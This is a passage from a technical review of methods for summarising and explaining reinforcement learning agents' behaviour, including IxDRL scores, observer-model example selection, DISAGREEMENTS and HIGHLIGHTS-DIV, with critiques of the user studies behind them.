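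The type of algorithm also complicates Riskiness. Sequeira and Gervasio explain that they used action probabilities because they had a policy-gradient algorithm. The 2022 paper, where StarCraft II was the only task, gives the same explanation. The Breakout agent learned action values, so it is unclear which formula produced its scores.

#### Average scores

Averaging each dimension over all time-steps gives a profile of the agent. Hopper's average Value was above 0.5, while the other two agents had negative averages. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute this partly to Hopper's superior performance. But each agent has its own value range, so the result shows only that Hopper spent most of its time near the top of its own range.

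A low average Confidence doesn't show that an agent is weak. The Hopper agent averaged −0.8 even though it performed well, while the StarCraft II agent averaged about zero and failed in most of its traces. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that strategic tasks demand clearer choices than cyclic ones such as hopping. The training method may also have contributed, because the Hopper agent was trained with soft actor-critic, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied.

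Following the score over time was more informative. Confidence in the foot joint rose to about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect. A designer could use this pattern to check that the agent is precise when it needs to be.

Incongruity averaged about zero for all three agents, which Sequeira and Gervasio attribute to the lack of randomness in the rewards. But the average would be near zero in a random game too, as the drowning frog shows. In StarCraft II, they found high Incongruity when the agent gained Banshees or the enemy received reinforcements, which are both partly random events. Hopper's Familiarity was close to 1, as expected of a trained robot repeating its usual movements. The study didn't test whether the score would fall in strange conditions.

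### Grouping traces by their scores

A single profile doesn't show differences between runs, so Sequeira and Gervasio also sorted the Breakout traces into groups with similar scores. They averaged each of the six available dimensions over each trace and measured the distances between the resulting sets of six numbers. A hierarchical clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the closest groups.

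To decide how many clusters to keep, they calculated the silhouette coefficient, which is high when items are close to their own cluster and far from the next nearest one. The coefficient was highest with 14 clusters, but they chose five, which they considered a better balance between the number of clusters and their sizes.

| Cluster | Traces | Mean lives left | Mean score | Mean length (time-steps) | What happened |
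|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 451 | 3.53 | 11.53 | 248 | Early in the game, little progress |
| 1 | 226 | 3.72 | 318.42 | 2,879 | Early in the game, very good progress |
| 2 | 70 | 1.00 | 359.00 | 740 | The ball got above the wall and destroyed it from there |
| 3 | 190 | 0.33 | 29.28 | 332 | Late in the game, with a few bricks left |
| 4 | 63 | 2.00 | 37.00 | 166 | The agent lost a life in the same way each time |

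These groups are more useful than the overall mean score of 110, which is not typical of any of them. The cluster mean is below 40 for 704 traces and above 300 for the other 296. Cluster 4 shows a specific fault for a designer to investigate, in which the agent misses the ball when it comes off the right-hand side near the bottom.

The clusters differ in both score and lives left, which is encouraging because the algorithm had access to neither. However, one of its six inputs, Value, estimates future score. Sequeira and Gervasio also had to watch videos to find out what each cluster meant. They did not compare their method with a simpler one, such as grouping traces by score and lives left, which might have revealed much the same stages of the game.

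All 70 traces in cluster 2 had the same score and length, as did all 63 in cluster 4. Sequeira and Gervasio report that the agent followed the same strategy each time, so these 133 traces probably contain only two distinct runs. The repetition also raises doubts about Stochasticity, which was highest in cluster 2. The researchers suggest that the agent's actions had no effect while the ball bounced above the wall, so rewards seemed to vary in what looked like the same situation. If so, Stochasticity was high because the agent couldn't predict its rewards, even though that stretch of play was almost perfectly repeatable.

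Averaging over a trace also discards the order of events. A run with one sharp drop in Confidence can have the same average as a run with mildly low Confidence throughout. For StarCraft II, Sequeira and colleagues kept the order by using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences to find their best alignment before measuring the distance between them. They could not use it for Breakout because the traces varied too much in length.

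The best StarCraft II grouping had eight clusters, but one contained a single trace, so the analysis used the second-best grouping, which had seven. The clusters separated traces by the type of infantry the agent started with. In three of them, the agent captured a building and gained siege tanks but then let the tanks wander around, a weakness that the success rate did not show and a clear target for further training.

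### Tracing scores to features of the task

A cluster or an unusual score shows a designer where to look, but the cause may still be unclear. To narrow down the cause, Sequeira and Gervasio used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among the features it used. SHAP starts from the average prediction and adds the features one at a time, recording how much each changes the prediction. Since a feature's effect can depend on which features were added before it, SHAP averages that effect over every possible order.

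Suppose a model predicts an agent's Confidence in using its Banshees, and the average prediction is 0.6. The prediction falls to 0.4 if the model receives only the fact that the aircraft have turned away from the command centre, to 0.5 if it receives only the fact that ground troops are under fire, and to 0 if it receives both. If the model receives the turn first, the turn accounts for −0.2 and the troops for −0.4. If it receives the troops first, the troops account for −0.1 and the turn for −0.5. Averaged over the two orders, the turn accounts for −0.35 and the troops for −0.25, which together make up the full drop of 0.6.

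The StarCraft II agent's own inputs were too low-level to be useful as explanations. Sequeira and Gervasio instead described each time-step with 529 readable features, such as the size of each force and its distance from the enemy. They trained a separate model to predict each of the agent's 13 scores from these features. The scores were for five overall dimensions, plus Confidence and Riskiness for each of four unit types.

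The models were trained on 80 per cent of the time-steps and tested on the rest. Sequeira and Gervasio report a training set of about 1.3 million time-steps, but 1,000 traces with the reported average length of 160 contain only 160,000, so the figure is probably ten times too high. They also split the data by time-step, not by trace, so neighbouring moments of one battle could appear in both the training and test sets. This makes the test easier than predicting a new battle.

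Most of the models were accurate, but those for Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity were not. Both scores depend on earlier time-steps, which the features didn't cover. Sequeira and Gervasio left both scores out of the analysis, so two of the dimensions most directly concerned with unexpected events were not attributed to task features.

As one would expect, the features that most influenced Value were the distance to the command centre and to the enemy generally, the health of both forces, and whether the agent was attacking the command centre.

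Sequeira and Gervasio also looked at individual moments with unusually high or low scores. In one trace, Confidence in using Banshees suddenly dropped around time-step 85. The replay showed the aircraft turning away from the command centre while the ground troops began to attack enemy infantry, and the SHAP values pointed to the same events. They concluded that the Banshees had to help the ground troops, and suggested changing the reward so that ground troops avoid fighting when aircraft are available.

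SHAP alone can't establish that explanation. It describes the model that predicts Confidence, and that model may rely on features that accompany the cause without being the cause. A direct test would be to replay the same moment without the ground fight and check whether Confidence recovers.

### Later uses

The study had no human participants. Sequeira and Gervasio call it a necessary first step towards identifying what the scores can reveal, and they intend the current toolkit for designers with expertise in reinforcement learning. No later published study appears to have tested whether its scores, clusters or videos help anyone understand an agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* criticises earlier summary methods for relying on user studies as their only form of evaluation, but IxDRL appears to have been evaluated without any.

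The public version of the toolkit does produce video highlights. According to Sequeira and Gervasio's documentation, it finds time-steps where a dimension is unusually high or low compared with the rest of the recorded runs, and cuts a clip around each. Users set the clip length and the maximum number of clips per dimension, and can request separate highlights for each cluster. Because the toolkit compares the agent with its own runs, a fault present throughout them won't stand out.

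Researchers at Airbus have since applied the idea to training. In *Explain to Gain*, Quintana-Amate, Stevens and colleagues (2025) fed introspective scores back into the learning algorithm so that it could adjust its settings as it learned. They tested this on two small tasks, CartPole and Taxi, and report significant improvements in performance.

An undated article from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) describes the same work. Most training follows a fixed schedule in which the agent explores widely at first and less later. The Airbus team instead used signals such as surprise and Riskiness to set the amount of exploration. With the best combinations, agents learned faster and more consistently than with the fixed schedule. Other combinations didn't help, and the best choice depended on the task and algorithm.

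In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, exploration rose and fell in waves. The article attributes the waves to the agent responding to its own uncertainty. If the team calculated Riskiness from action probabilities, as IxDRL does, the method itself could also have produced some of the waves, because encouraging exploration brings the probabilities closer together, which lowers Riskiness and so changes the amount of exploration again. In any case, a signal that improves training may still not help a person understand the agent.

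## Choosing examples by what the observer will infer or compare

IxDRL's scores, like visit counts and value gaps, come entirely from the agent, so every viewer gets the same examples. An alternative approach models how an observer learns from examples, then picks the ones that would teach that observer the most.

### Machine teaching

Machine teaching is the search for examples from which a particular learner would best acquire something the teacher already knows. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, apply it to agents as follows:

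$$\max_{T\subseteq\mathcal D}\ \rho\big(\hat\pi(T,M),\,\pi^*\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |T|=k$$

Here 𝒟 is the full set of recorded states and actions, T is the summary, k is the budget and M is the model of the learner. The learner reconstructs a policy π̂ from the summary, and ρ measures how closely π̂ matches the agent's real policy π*. Under this objective, a clip's value depends on the other clips in the summary and on M.

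Researchers mostly use two kinds of learner for M. An inverse reinforcement learner infers which rewards would make the observed behaviour sensible, then uses them to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. An imitation learner predicts, without inferring any goal, that the agent will do whatever it did in the most similar state shown.

These learners can need different demonstrations. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, describe a delivery robot that loses 1 point for every step and 3 for crossing mud. Suppose it makes 100 deliveries of four kinds:

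| Situation | Deliveries | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 70 | Goes straight |
| One patch of mud, two extra steps to go round | 15 | Goes round |
| One patch of mud, four extra steps to go round | 5 | Goes straight |
| Three patches of mud, four extra steps to go round | 10 | Goes round |

The summary has room for two demonstrations. An inverse reinforcement learner who knows the penalty for each step, but not the penalty for mud, should see the two deliveries with one patch of mud. The robot takes the short detour, which shows that a patch is at least as bad as two steps, but not the long one, which shows that a patch is no worse than four. Three patches must then be at least as bad as six steps, so the robot will take a four-step detour to avoid them. The learner predicts all 100 deliveries correctly.

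The same pair would mislead an imitation learner that judges similarity by adding the difference in patches to the difference in extra steps. By that measure, open ground is closest to the short detour, so the learner predicts a detour where there is no mud. It also gets the three patches wrong and predicts only 20 deliveries correctly. Its best pair is open ground and the short detour, which raises the number of correct predictions to 95. But the clip of open ground gives the inverse reinforcement learner no information about mud, and without a clip of the long detour, that learner can't predict how the robot would handle that case.

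### Communicating a robot's objectives

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, used inverse reinforcement learning as their model of people, a year before Huang's work on critical states. Their observer assigns a probability to each possible set of reward weights θ and updates it after watching trajectories ξ₁ to ξₙ:

$$P(\theta\mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)\ \propto\ P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\xi_i\mid\theta)$$

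The algorithm repeatedly adds the example that most increases the probability of the true weights. It stops at ten examples, or earlier if no other example would help.

The choice of examples depends heavily on P(ξ | θ), the probability the observer assigns to a trajectory ξ given weights θ. An exact learner rules out any weights for which the trajectory is not optimal. People can't judge trajectories that finely, so Huang and colleagues also built five approximate learners. These compared the observed trajectory with the optimal one by lost reward, physical distance, or whether both followed the same broad strategy. Depending on the learner, a large difference either eliminated the weights or made them less likely.

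They tested the models with a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway with one other vehicle. In some situations the car had to make a choice, such as whether to merge ahead of the other vehicle or behind it. The 161 participants who passed an attention check each saw the examples chosen by one model. Participants then looked at six new situations, picked which of four trajectories matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. If the answer was wrong, the rating counted as negative.

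The exact model selected only one example, because in theory that was enough to eliminate every wrong set of weights. The best approximate model eliminated weights only when the trajectories were physically far apart, and its examples led to significantly higher scores (p = 0.025). However, Huang and colleagues used the same participants' results to identify it as the best of five, which biases the comparison in its favour. It did not significantly outperform eight randomly chosen examples shown to a further 28 people (p = 0.23).

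The participants' errors suggested that this was because people who had seen the car use one strategy, such as merging ahead, tended to assume it always would. They did worse on the opposite strategy than people who had seen neither strategy. The model didn't predict this, because the same reward weights can produce either strategy, depending on the traffic.

Huang and colleagues therefore added examples to cover every strategy once further examples stopped improving the modelled belief. They tested this on 53 new people in two groups. Examples chosen using the observer model with added coverage beat random examples (p = 0.049), but random examples chosen for coverage did not (p = 0.159). The first result is borderline and uncorrected for multiple comparisons, so it is modest evidence for modelling the observer. The method also needed the coverage rule to make up for a mistake in the model.

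### When the assumed learner is wrong

Lage and colleagues tested what happens when a summary is built for one kind of learner but shown to another. They built summaries for two kinds of simulated learner and gave each summary to both. The table shows the proportion of unseen actions that the learners predicted correctly in two domains, an HIV treatment simulator and a grid of coloured tiles.

| Summary built for | HIV, imitation learner | HIV, inverse reinforcement learner | Grid, imitation learner | Grid, inverse reinforcement learner |
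|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.91 |

On the grid, the wrong summary reduced both learners to roughly the level of guessing (0.20). But in a third domain, a small version of Pac-Man, the inverse reinforcement learner did about as well with either summary.

Lage and colleagues then showed these HIV and grid summaries to 147 people, who each saw one summary and predicted nine further actions. For HIV treatment, accuracy averaged 0.45 with the imitation summary and 0.33 with the other (p < 0.001), compared with 0.25 for guessing. This fits how people described their reasoning, as 78 per cent said they had looked for similar patients and only one person described inferring the purpose of a treatment. The layout may also have contributed, because the imitation summary showed 12 separate states and the other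 showed four sequences of three.

On the grid, the choice of summary made no significant difference, with averages of 0.38 and 0.37. Of the participants, 27 per cent described something like inferring rewards, 15 per cent described imitation, and the rest were too vague to classify. Those who described inferring rewards got 0.66 of their predictions right, compared with 0.27 for those who described imitation. This doesn't prove that inferring rewards is the better method, because people gave their descriptions after the task, and anyone who had found the pattern would naturally describe it in terms of the agent's rewards.

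Some participants also relied on features that the models did not include. In the grid task, a few thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told it responded only to tile colour. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shapes of the bar charts. A designer who models people as the right kind of learner can therefore still choose the wrong examples by misjudging what they notice.

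Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, question whether the viewer needs to reconstruct the whole policy. They study people who can take control from an agent. Someone deciding when to take over from a car hardly needs to know that it changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. Yet clips of empty roads still score well on reconstruction accuracy if the car meets them often, just as one of the two demonstrations in the imitation learner's best pair was on open ground.

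The summary score they tested with people nevertheless measured reconstruction. For each candidate summary, they trained a classifier to imitate the agent, then calculated the average log-probability it gave to the agent's actions in other recorded states. There were too many possible summaries to check them all, so they searched with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combined and improved promising ones.

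In their driving study, the agent used a well-trained policy in three lanes and a crude one in the leftmost lane. Participants watched a five-episode summary with either a high or a low score, then decided which of two paused scenarios needed a human driver. Those who saw the high-scoring summary did better (160 participants, p = 0.02). However, the low-scoring summary was a deliberately weak baseline, and the study did not compare the high-scoring summary with summaries of random or important states. In an earlier pilot, people who saw a summary with collisions tended to match it to an agent that collided, regardless of its speed or lane changes. The classifier does not have this bias, so it can overestimate how much people learn from the rest of a clip.

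### Following the observer's current belief

A fixed summary also takes no account of what a viewer already believes. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein address this in a chapter of *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Their method represents the user's current belief as a sample of N possible reward functions, R₁ to R_N. It assumes that a user who believed in reward function R would expect the agent to choose action a with probability

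$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q^R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q^R(s,a')}}$$

where Q^R is the action value under R, and a larger α means that the user expects the agent to choose its best action more consistently. Demonstrating action a in state s then earns a score of

$$R_E=\frac{P(a\mid s,R^*)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}P(a\mid s,R_i)}$$

where R* is the agent's true reward function. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.9 but the user's belief gives it 0.3, the demonstration scores 3. If the user already gives it 0.9, the score is 1. The method plans a sequence of demonstrations with the highest discounted total, and uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what the user would believe after seeing them.

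Unlike a plain measure of surprise, this ratio favours actions that are more likely under the true reward than under the user's belief. But it can also favour unrepresentative behaviour. If the agent takes an action 2 per cent of the time and the user expects it 0.2 per cent of the time, that action scores 10, more than the common action above. Taking the logarithm of the ratio and weighting it by how often the agent takes the action would reduce this problem.

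Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with three goals of different value. They report lower policy loss than baseline methods and more accurate reward estimates at all three goals. The user was simulated and learned exactly as the method assumes, so the result shows that the optimisation works but not that people would benefit. They plan a study with people.

Measuring a real user's belief requires asking questions. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, quiz users on what a robot will do in selected states. They choose the questions that best distinguish between a set of candidate policies the user might have in mind, then show examples that should increase the user's belief in the correct one. They tested this in simulation and with 30 people, and concluded that personalised summaries are useful. The method can only recognise misconceptions in its candidate set,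 so it would mistake any other misconception for one of those.

Lee and colleagues use tests to correct their model of the user during teaching. The system tracks many beliefs the person might hold about the reward weights and favours those that fit the demonstrations and the person's answers. In the mud example, someone who predicts a four-step detour around one patch has probably overestimated the penalty for crossing mud. The system shows the correct route, gives another demonstration aimed at that misunderstanding, and tests the person again.

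The analysis covered 204 people in three groups. One group saw demonstrations fixed in advance, another also received tests and feedback, and the third received the full treatment. Everyone learned two tasks and then predicted the agent's route in new settings. Their average regret, the reward their predicted routes would lose compared with the best ones, was 0.42, 0.29 and 0.24 respectively. Only the 43 per cent reduction from the fixed demonstrations to the full treatment was significant (p = 0.027), and it came mostly from the harder task.

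The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group, so the full treatment's better results didn't come from providing more material. But the full treatment also gave people practice at making predictions, which was the task in the final test, so the study can't fully separate the benefit of practice from the benefit of tracking beliefs. Lee and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how well people felt they understood the agent.

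A simpler way to personalise a summary is to let the user request examples. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, combined requested examples with ones chosen by a Bayesian user model. People formed an accurate picture of the agent faster with this combination than with non-interactive approaches, and they preferred it. Qian and Unhelkar acknowledge that requests alone are not enough, because users may not know what they have failed to understand.

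### Choosing moments where two agents disagree

Someone choosing between two agents can ignore everything the agents do in the same way. Separate summaries are poorly suited to this task. Two competent agents may have the same critical states and act identically in all of them, which makes their HIGHLIGHTS summaries look alike even if their policies differ elsewhere. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir present DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that compares two agents in the same situations:

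1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. At each time-step, the algorithm checks which action the other agent, the disagreer, would take.
2. If the actions differ, the algorithm saves the state and runs the disagreer from there for h time-steps, recording the result.
3. It restores the saved state, and the leader continues until the next disagreement.
4. After ten games, the agents swap roles and the process repeats, because the leader determines which situations arise.
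5. The algorithm pairs each of the disagreer's paths with the leader's path from the same state. It ranks the pairs by importance and keeps the top five, leaving out those that overlap too much.

To measure importance, the algorithm first rescales each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1. It then adds both agents' values for the final state on each path and takes the difference:

$$I=\big|V(s^{L}_{+h})-V(s^{D}_{+h})\big|,\qquad V(s)=V^{L}(s)+V^{D}(s)$$

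L and D stand for the leader and the disagreer. Comparing final states filters out trivial disagreements, such as when one agent overtakes on the left and the other on the right but both end up in the same place. If the two agents value the leader's final state at 0.8 and 0.7, and the disagreer's at 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is (0.8 + 0.7) − (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.0.

The formula can miss conflicts between agents' priorities. Suppose a fast car and a cautious car each value their own final state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.2. The values for each final state add up to 1.1, so the importance is zero. Yet Amitai and Amir use this kind of choice, between a safer car and a faster one, to explain why people need to compare agents. The formula is better at finding cases where both agents rate the same outcome higher.

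The user studies fit this pattern. In the first, 74 people tried to pick the better of two Frogger agents. The three pairs came from agents that averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. Participants who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries did significantly better on every pair than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries (p < 0.001 for both pairs with the strongest agent, and p = 0.018 for the third). Some of the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the strongest agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed it leaping between logs.

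In the second study, 45 people judged which of two highway agents showed more of a certain trait. The agents had different rewards, so they differed more in priorities than in skill. DISAGREEMENTS was significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for only one of the two pairs (p = 0.014). Amitai and Amir attribute most of that advantage to chance. One agent in that pair was trained to keep its distance, but every HIGHLIGHTS clip of it showed it in the bottom lane, which the other agent preferred. Neither study found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction.

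DISAGREEMENTS showed both agents on one screen, starting from the same state, while HIGHLIGHTS used a separate video for each agent. The studies therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from selecting disagreements and how much from the side-by-side view.

### Showing what changed after an update

A later study kept the side-by-side view constant and varied only the situation on show. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people to correct an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system proposed a new policy, chosen from a set trained in advance to fit the corrections best. Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse. The 280 people whose results they analysed were in four groups:

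- 69 received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the update took effect automatically
- 62 saw the old and new policies on the board where they had given their corrections
- 76 saw both policies on a random board
- 73 saw both policies on the board where their scores differed most

Everyone except those in the notice-only group then chose which policy to keep. Solomon and colleagues judged these choices by the policies' average scores over 18 boards. People who saw the board with the greatest contrast chose correctly most often, and their advantage was largest when the update was harmful. In those cases, they chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for people who saw the original board, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

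The original board was better for judging whether the update had worked on that board. When the update had worked, people who saw the original board chose correctly 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for those who saw the greatest contrast. A user checking whether a particular fault is gone therefore needs a different demonstration from a user deciding whether to adopt the update everywhere. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly among the three groups that saw demonstrations.

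The published test statistics are too large for an analysis with one result per participant, so Solomon and colleagues seem to have treated each person's repeated choices as independent. That would make the p-values too small. The gap of about 31 percentage points for harmful updates is still large.

Choosing the board with the greatest contrast can also mislead. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 6 points on an eighteenth. It is better by about 0.6 points on average, but a rule that picks the largest difference in either direction would show the one board where it is worse. The rule also requires both policies' scores on every board, and a system with those scores could also report the average.

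### When modelling the observer should help

To be useful, an observer model must rank summaries in the right order, but it need not predict people's answers accurately. The simulated learners in Lage and colleagues' study got 67% to 78% of the HIV test questions right with matching summaries, far above the human averages. Even so, the summary built for imitation also worked better for people, most of whom relied on similarity. The high-scoring summary in Menkes and colleagues' driving study helped people too. On the coloured grid, however, the models predicted large differences between summaries, and these did not appear in people's results.

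The type of agent also matters. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the agent acts well according to its own rewards. If a frog drowns because it can't see far enough, a viewer who makes this assumption may conclude that its rewards don't penalise drowning. An imitation model avoids this error because it doesn't infer goals. Comparing the frog with a better agent can show that the behaviour is a failing.

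In their reconstruction studies, Huang, Lage, Menkes, Lee and their colleagues compared examples chosen with an observer model against random, mismatched, low-scoring or fixed examples. None of them compared an observer model directly with state importance, so any argument for preferring observer models to scores computed from the agent alone depends partly on how the methods work.

Observer models should work better than other criteria when a person needs to predict everyday trade-offs in new situations, especially if the system can test that person's understanding. The robot's choice between mud and a detour is never dangerous, so it would score low on state importance, but two good examples are enough to explain it. Choosing examples by comparison should help when two agents behave alike in their critical states.

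Scores computed from the agent are safer when the audience is unknown or the main concern is rare danger. If the delivery robot drove into a river once in 10,000 deliveries, a viewer who never learned this could still predict 99.99 per cent of its behaviour. Selecting examples with an observer model only to maximise overall accuracy would therefore give the river very low priority. State importance would rank it near the top, provided the robot's own value estimates reflected the danger.

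## Combining and presenting the chosen moments

Ranking moments by state importance alone could fill the delivery robot's summary with clips of rivers. Similar states usually have similar action values and therefore similar scores, so the five top-scoring moments can be five versions of the same event. The minimum gap in HIGHLIGHTS doesn't prevent this, because it only stops clips from overlapping in time. Pac-Man can escape from a ghost, wander for 50 time-steps and then escape again in almost the same way. Visit counts have the same problem, since a search for the most frequent state will find thousands of near-identical clips.

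### Two rules for keeping clips different

Amir and Amir developed a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to reduce repetition in the summary. The basic HIGHLIGHTS algorithm compares each new state with the least important one in the summary. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares it with the most similar one instead, and replaces that state's clip if the new state is more important. A moderately important clip can then stay in the summary as long as nothing more important resembles it.

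Sequeira and Gervasio use a different rule. When a new candidate would take the summary over its budget of k clips, they consider all k + 1 together and keep the k clips that maximise

$$\max_{i\neq j} d(s_i,s_j)\;\times\;\min_{i\neq j} d(s_i,s_j)$$

where d is a distance between 0 and 1. The first term favours a wide range of situations, and the second penalises near-duplicates.

Suppose a Frogger summary has room for three of five candidate clips. For simplicity, each clip has a position on a line, and the distance between two clips is the difference between their positions.

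| Clip | Importance | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A: on a log, lilypad ahead | 100 | 0.00 |
| B: on a second log, lilypad ahead | 95 | 0.05 |
| C: on a third log, lilypad ahead | 98 | 0.10 |
| D: on the road between two cars | 60 | 0.60 |
| E: in a bottom corner of the screen | 40 | 1.00 |

Ranking by importance alone selects A, C and B, which all show a frog about to reach a lilypad.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV can't repair a summary that starts out repetitive. If the clips arrive in the order A, B, C, D, E, the three log clips fill the summary first. D is most similar to C but less important, so the algorithm rejects it, and it rejects E too. If the order is A, D, E, B, C, the first three clips again fill the summary. B is most similar to A but less important, so the algorithm rejects it. It rejects C for the same reason, and the viewer sees A, D and E.

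Sequeira and Gervasio's rule gives A, D and E in either order. When the candidates are A, B, D and E, for example, the possible summaries score as follows:

| Clip removed | Largest distance | Smallest distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

This rule ignores importance, so a dull clip at position 0.50 would replace D and raise the product from 0.40 to 0.50. Sequeira and Gervasio reduce this problem by applying the rule only to clips that already qualify under an interestingness element, and by favouring the most extreme examples of that element. The product also depends only on the largest and smallest distances between clips. Four clips at positions 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 therefore score the same as four at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, although the first set is two pairs of near-duplicates.

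Huber and colleagues' offline version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids the ordering problem by ranking all the recorded states first. It then works down the list, skipping any state too similar to one already in the summary or its surrounding clip. The researchers set the cut-off at the 3rd percentile of the distances between 1,000 randomly chosen states. With a cut-off of 0.15, this method would also choose A, D and E.

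All three methods depend on the distance measure. Huber and colleagues compared raw pixels, so the same escape in opposite corners of the maze could count as different situations. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest visual difference or the time between visits, but measuring by time could separate two identical river crossings that happen a thousand games apart. Variety also has to be useful. A summary that mixed all of Sequeira and Gervasio's elements did poorly with users.

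### Testing varied summaries

Amir and Amir's second experiment compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with basic HIGHLIGHTS and random clips. It used the same three Pac-Man agents and task as the first, with 48 new participants. On the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, the odds of choosing the better agent were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with basic HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.007). If half the participants were right with basic HIGHLIGHTS, about 81 per cent would be right with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The two versions did not differ significantly on the other two comparisons.

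Against random clips, the odds ratio across all three comparisons was 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 3.06 for basic HIGHLIGHTS. On the hardest comparison, participants who saw the basic version did worse than those who saw it in the first experiment, which may have exaggerated the benefit of variety. The difference between the two versions remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the basic version's results from both experiments.

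Participants' comments suggest why variety helped. Many mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent, or one in which the stronger agent ate ghosts. Everyone apparently saw the same five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of each agent, so much of the effect could have come from one or two lucky selections. Testing several summaries of each agent, built from different recordings, would show whether the algorithm finds such clips reliably.

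Participants' confidence was again an unreliable indicator of their accuracy. They were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with the basic version on both the hardest and the easiest comparisons, but significantly more accurate only on the hardest.

### Context and labels

A clip also has to make clear which moment it was chosen to show. The build-up takes up almost three-quarters of a HIGHLIGHTS clip, while Sequeira and Gervasio put the selected moment in the middle. When clip length is fixed, a longer build-up leaves less time to show whether a risky move succeeded.

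Sequeira and Gervasio noticed that viewers sometimes couldn't tell which part of a clip mattered, which is a serious problem when the agent's behaviour changes at every time-step. They therefore faded each clip in and out to draw attention to the selected moment while keeping its context visible. Huber and colleagues borrowed the idea but put a one-second black screen between clips. The Atari version of Pac-Man also flickers because it doesn't draw every object in every frame, so they combined each frame with the one before it. This reduced the flicker but made some pellets show through the ghosts.

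None of this shows the viewer how typical a clip is. If a frog drowns in one of four clips, a viewer could easily conclude that it drowns in a quarter of its crossings, when it might really drown in one in 50. Amir and Amir found that participants sometimes based their choice of agent on a single event. They recommend telling viewers how likely the situations in a summary are, so that people don't give rare events too much or too little weight.

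They also want viewers to have more information about the summary itself, because viewers' confidence poorly matched their accuracy. Each clip could have a label giving the reason it was chosen and how common such moments are, such as "chosen because a wrong move here would do the most damage; about 1 in 400 time-steps is like this". Without the reason, viewers might think emergencies are typical. Estimating the frequency requires a definition of "like this", so it depends on the same distance measure as the diversity rules. Amir and Amir did not test labels with either kind of information.

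Amir and Amir point out that video works for robots, cars and game characters, but that a personal assistant might need a display of the features of each situation instead.

### Adding saliency maps

A clip shows what an agent did but not what information it used. Huber and colleagues tried to show this information by adding saliency maps, which marked the influential parts of the screen in green. Their method starts from the neural network's value for the chosen action and works backwards through the layers, dividing that value among the neurons that contributed to it. In the layers that process the image, it follows only the largest contributor, so the map marks a few areas instead of most of the maze.

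They recruited 134 people and divided them into four groups, which saw either random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without maps. This design separates the effect of choosing better moments from the effect of adding maps. The three Pac-Man agents had different rewards: one used the normal game score, one earned points only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, described the strategy in words, and chose the better player from each pair of agents.

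| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for identifying important objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Proportion of correct choices between agents | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Better clips improved object scores without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). They also improved choices between agents, but this improvement was significant only without maps (p = 0.014).

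The maps produced no significant improvement in either task. With random clips, the improvement in people's choices between agents fell just short of significance (p = 0.062), but the object score fell by half. The tests appear to have been one-sided, for improvement only, and the p-value for that fall was 0.965, so a test for harm would have given roughly 0.035. Maps on badly chosen clips may therefore have misled people about what was important to the agent. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, people who saw maps wrote slightly better descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088), mainly because more of them noticed that the agents attended to the area around Pac-Man.

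Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. Some found the green areas hard to follow in a video. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when in fact it hadn't yet learned what to look at.

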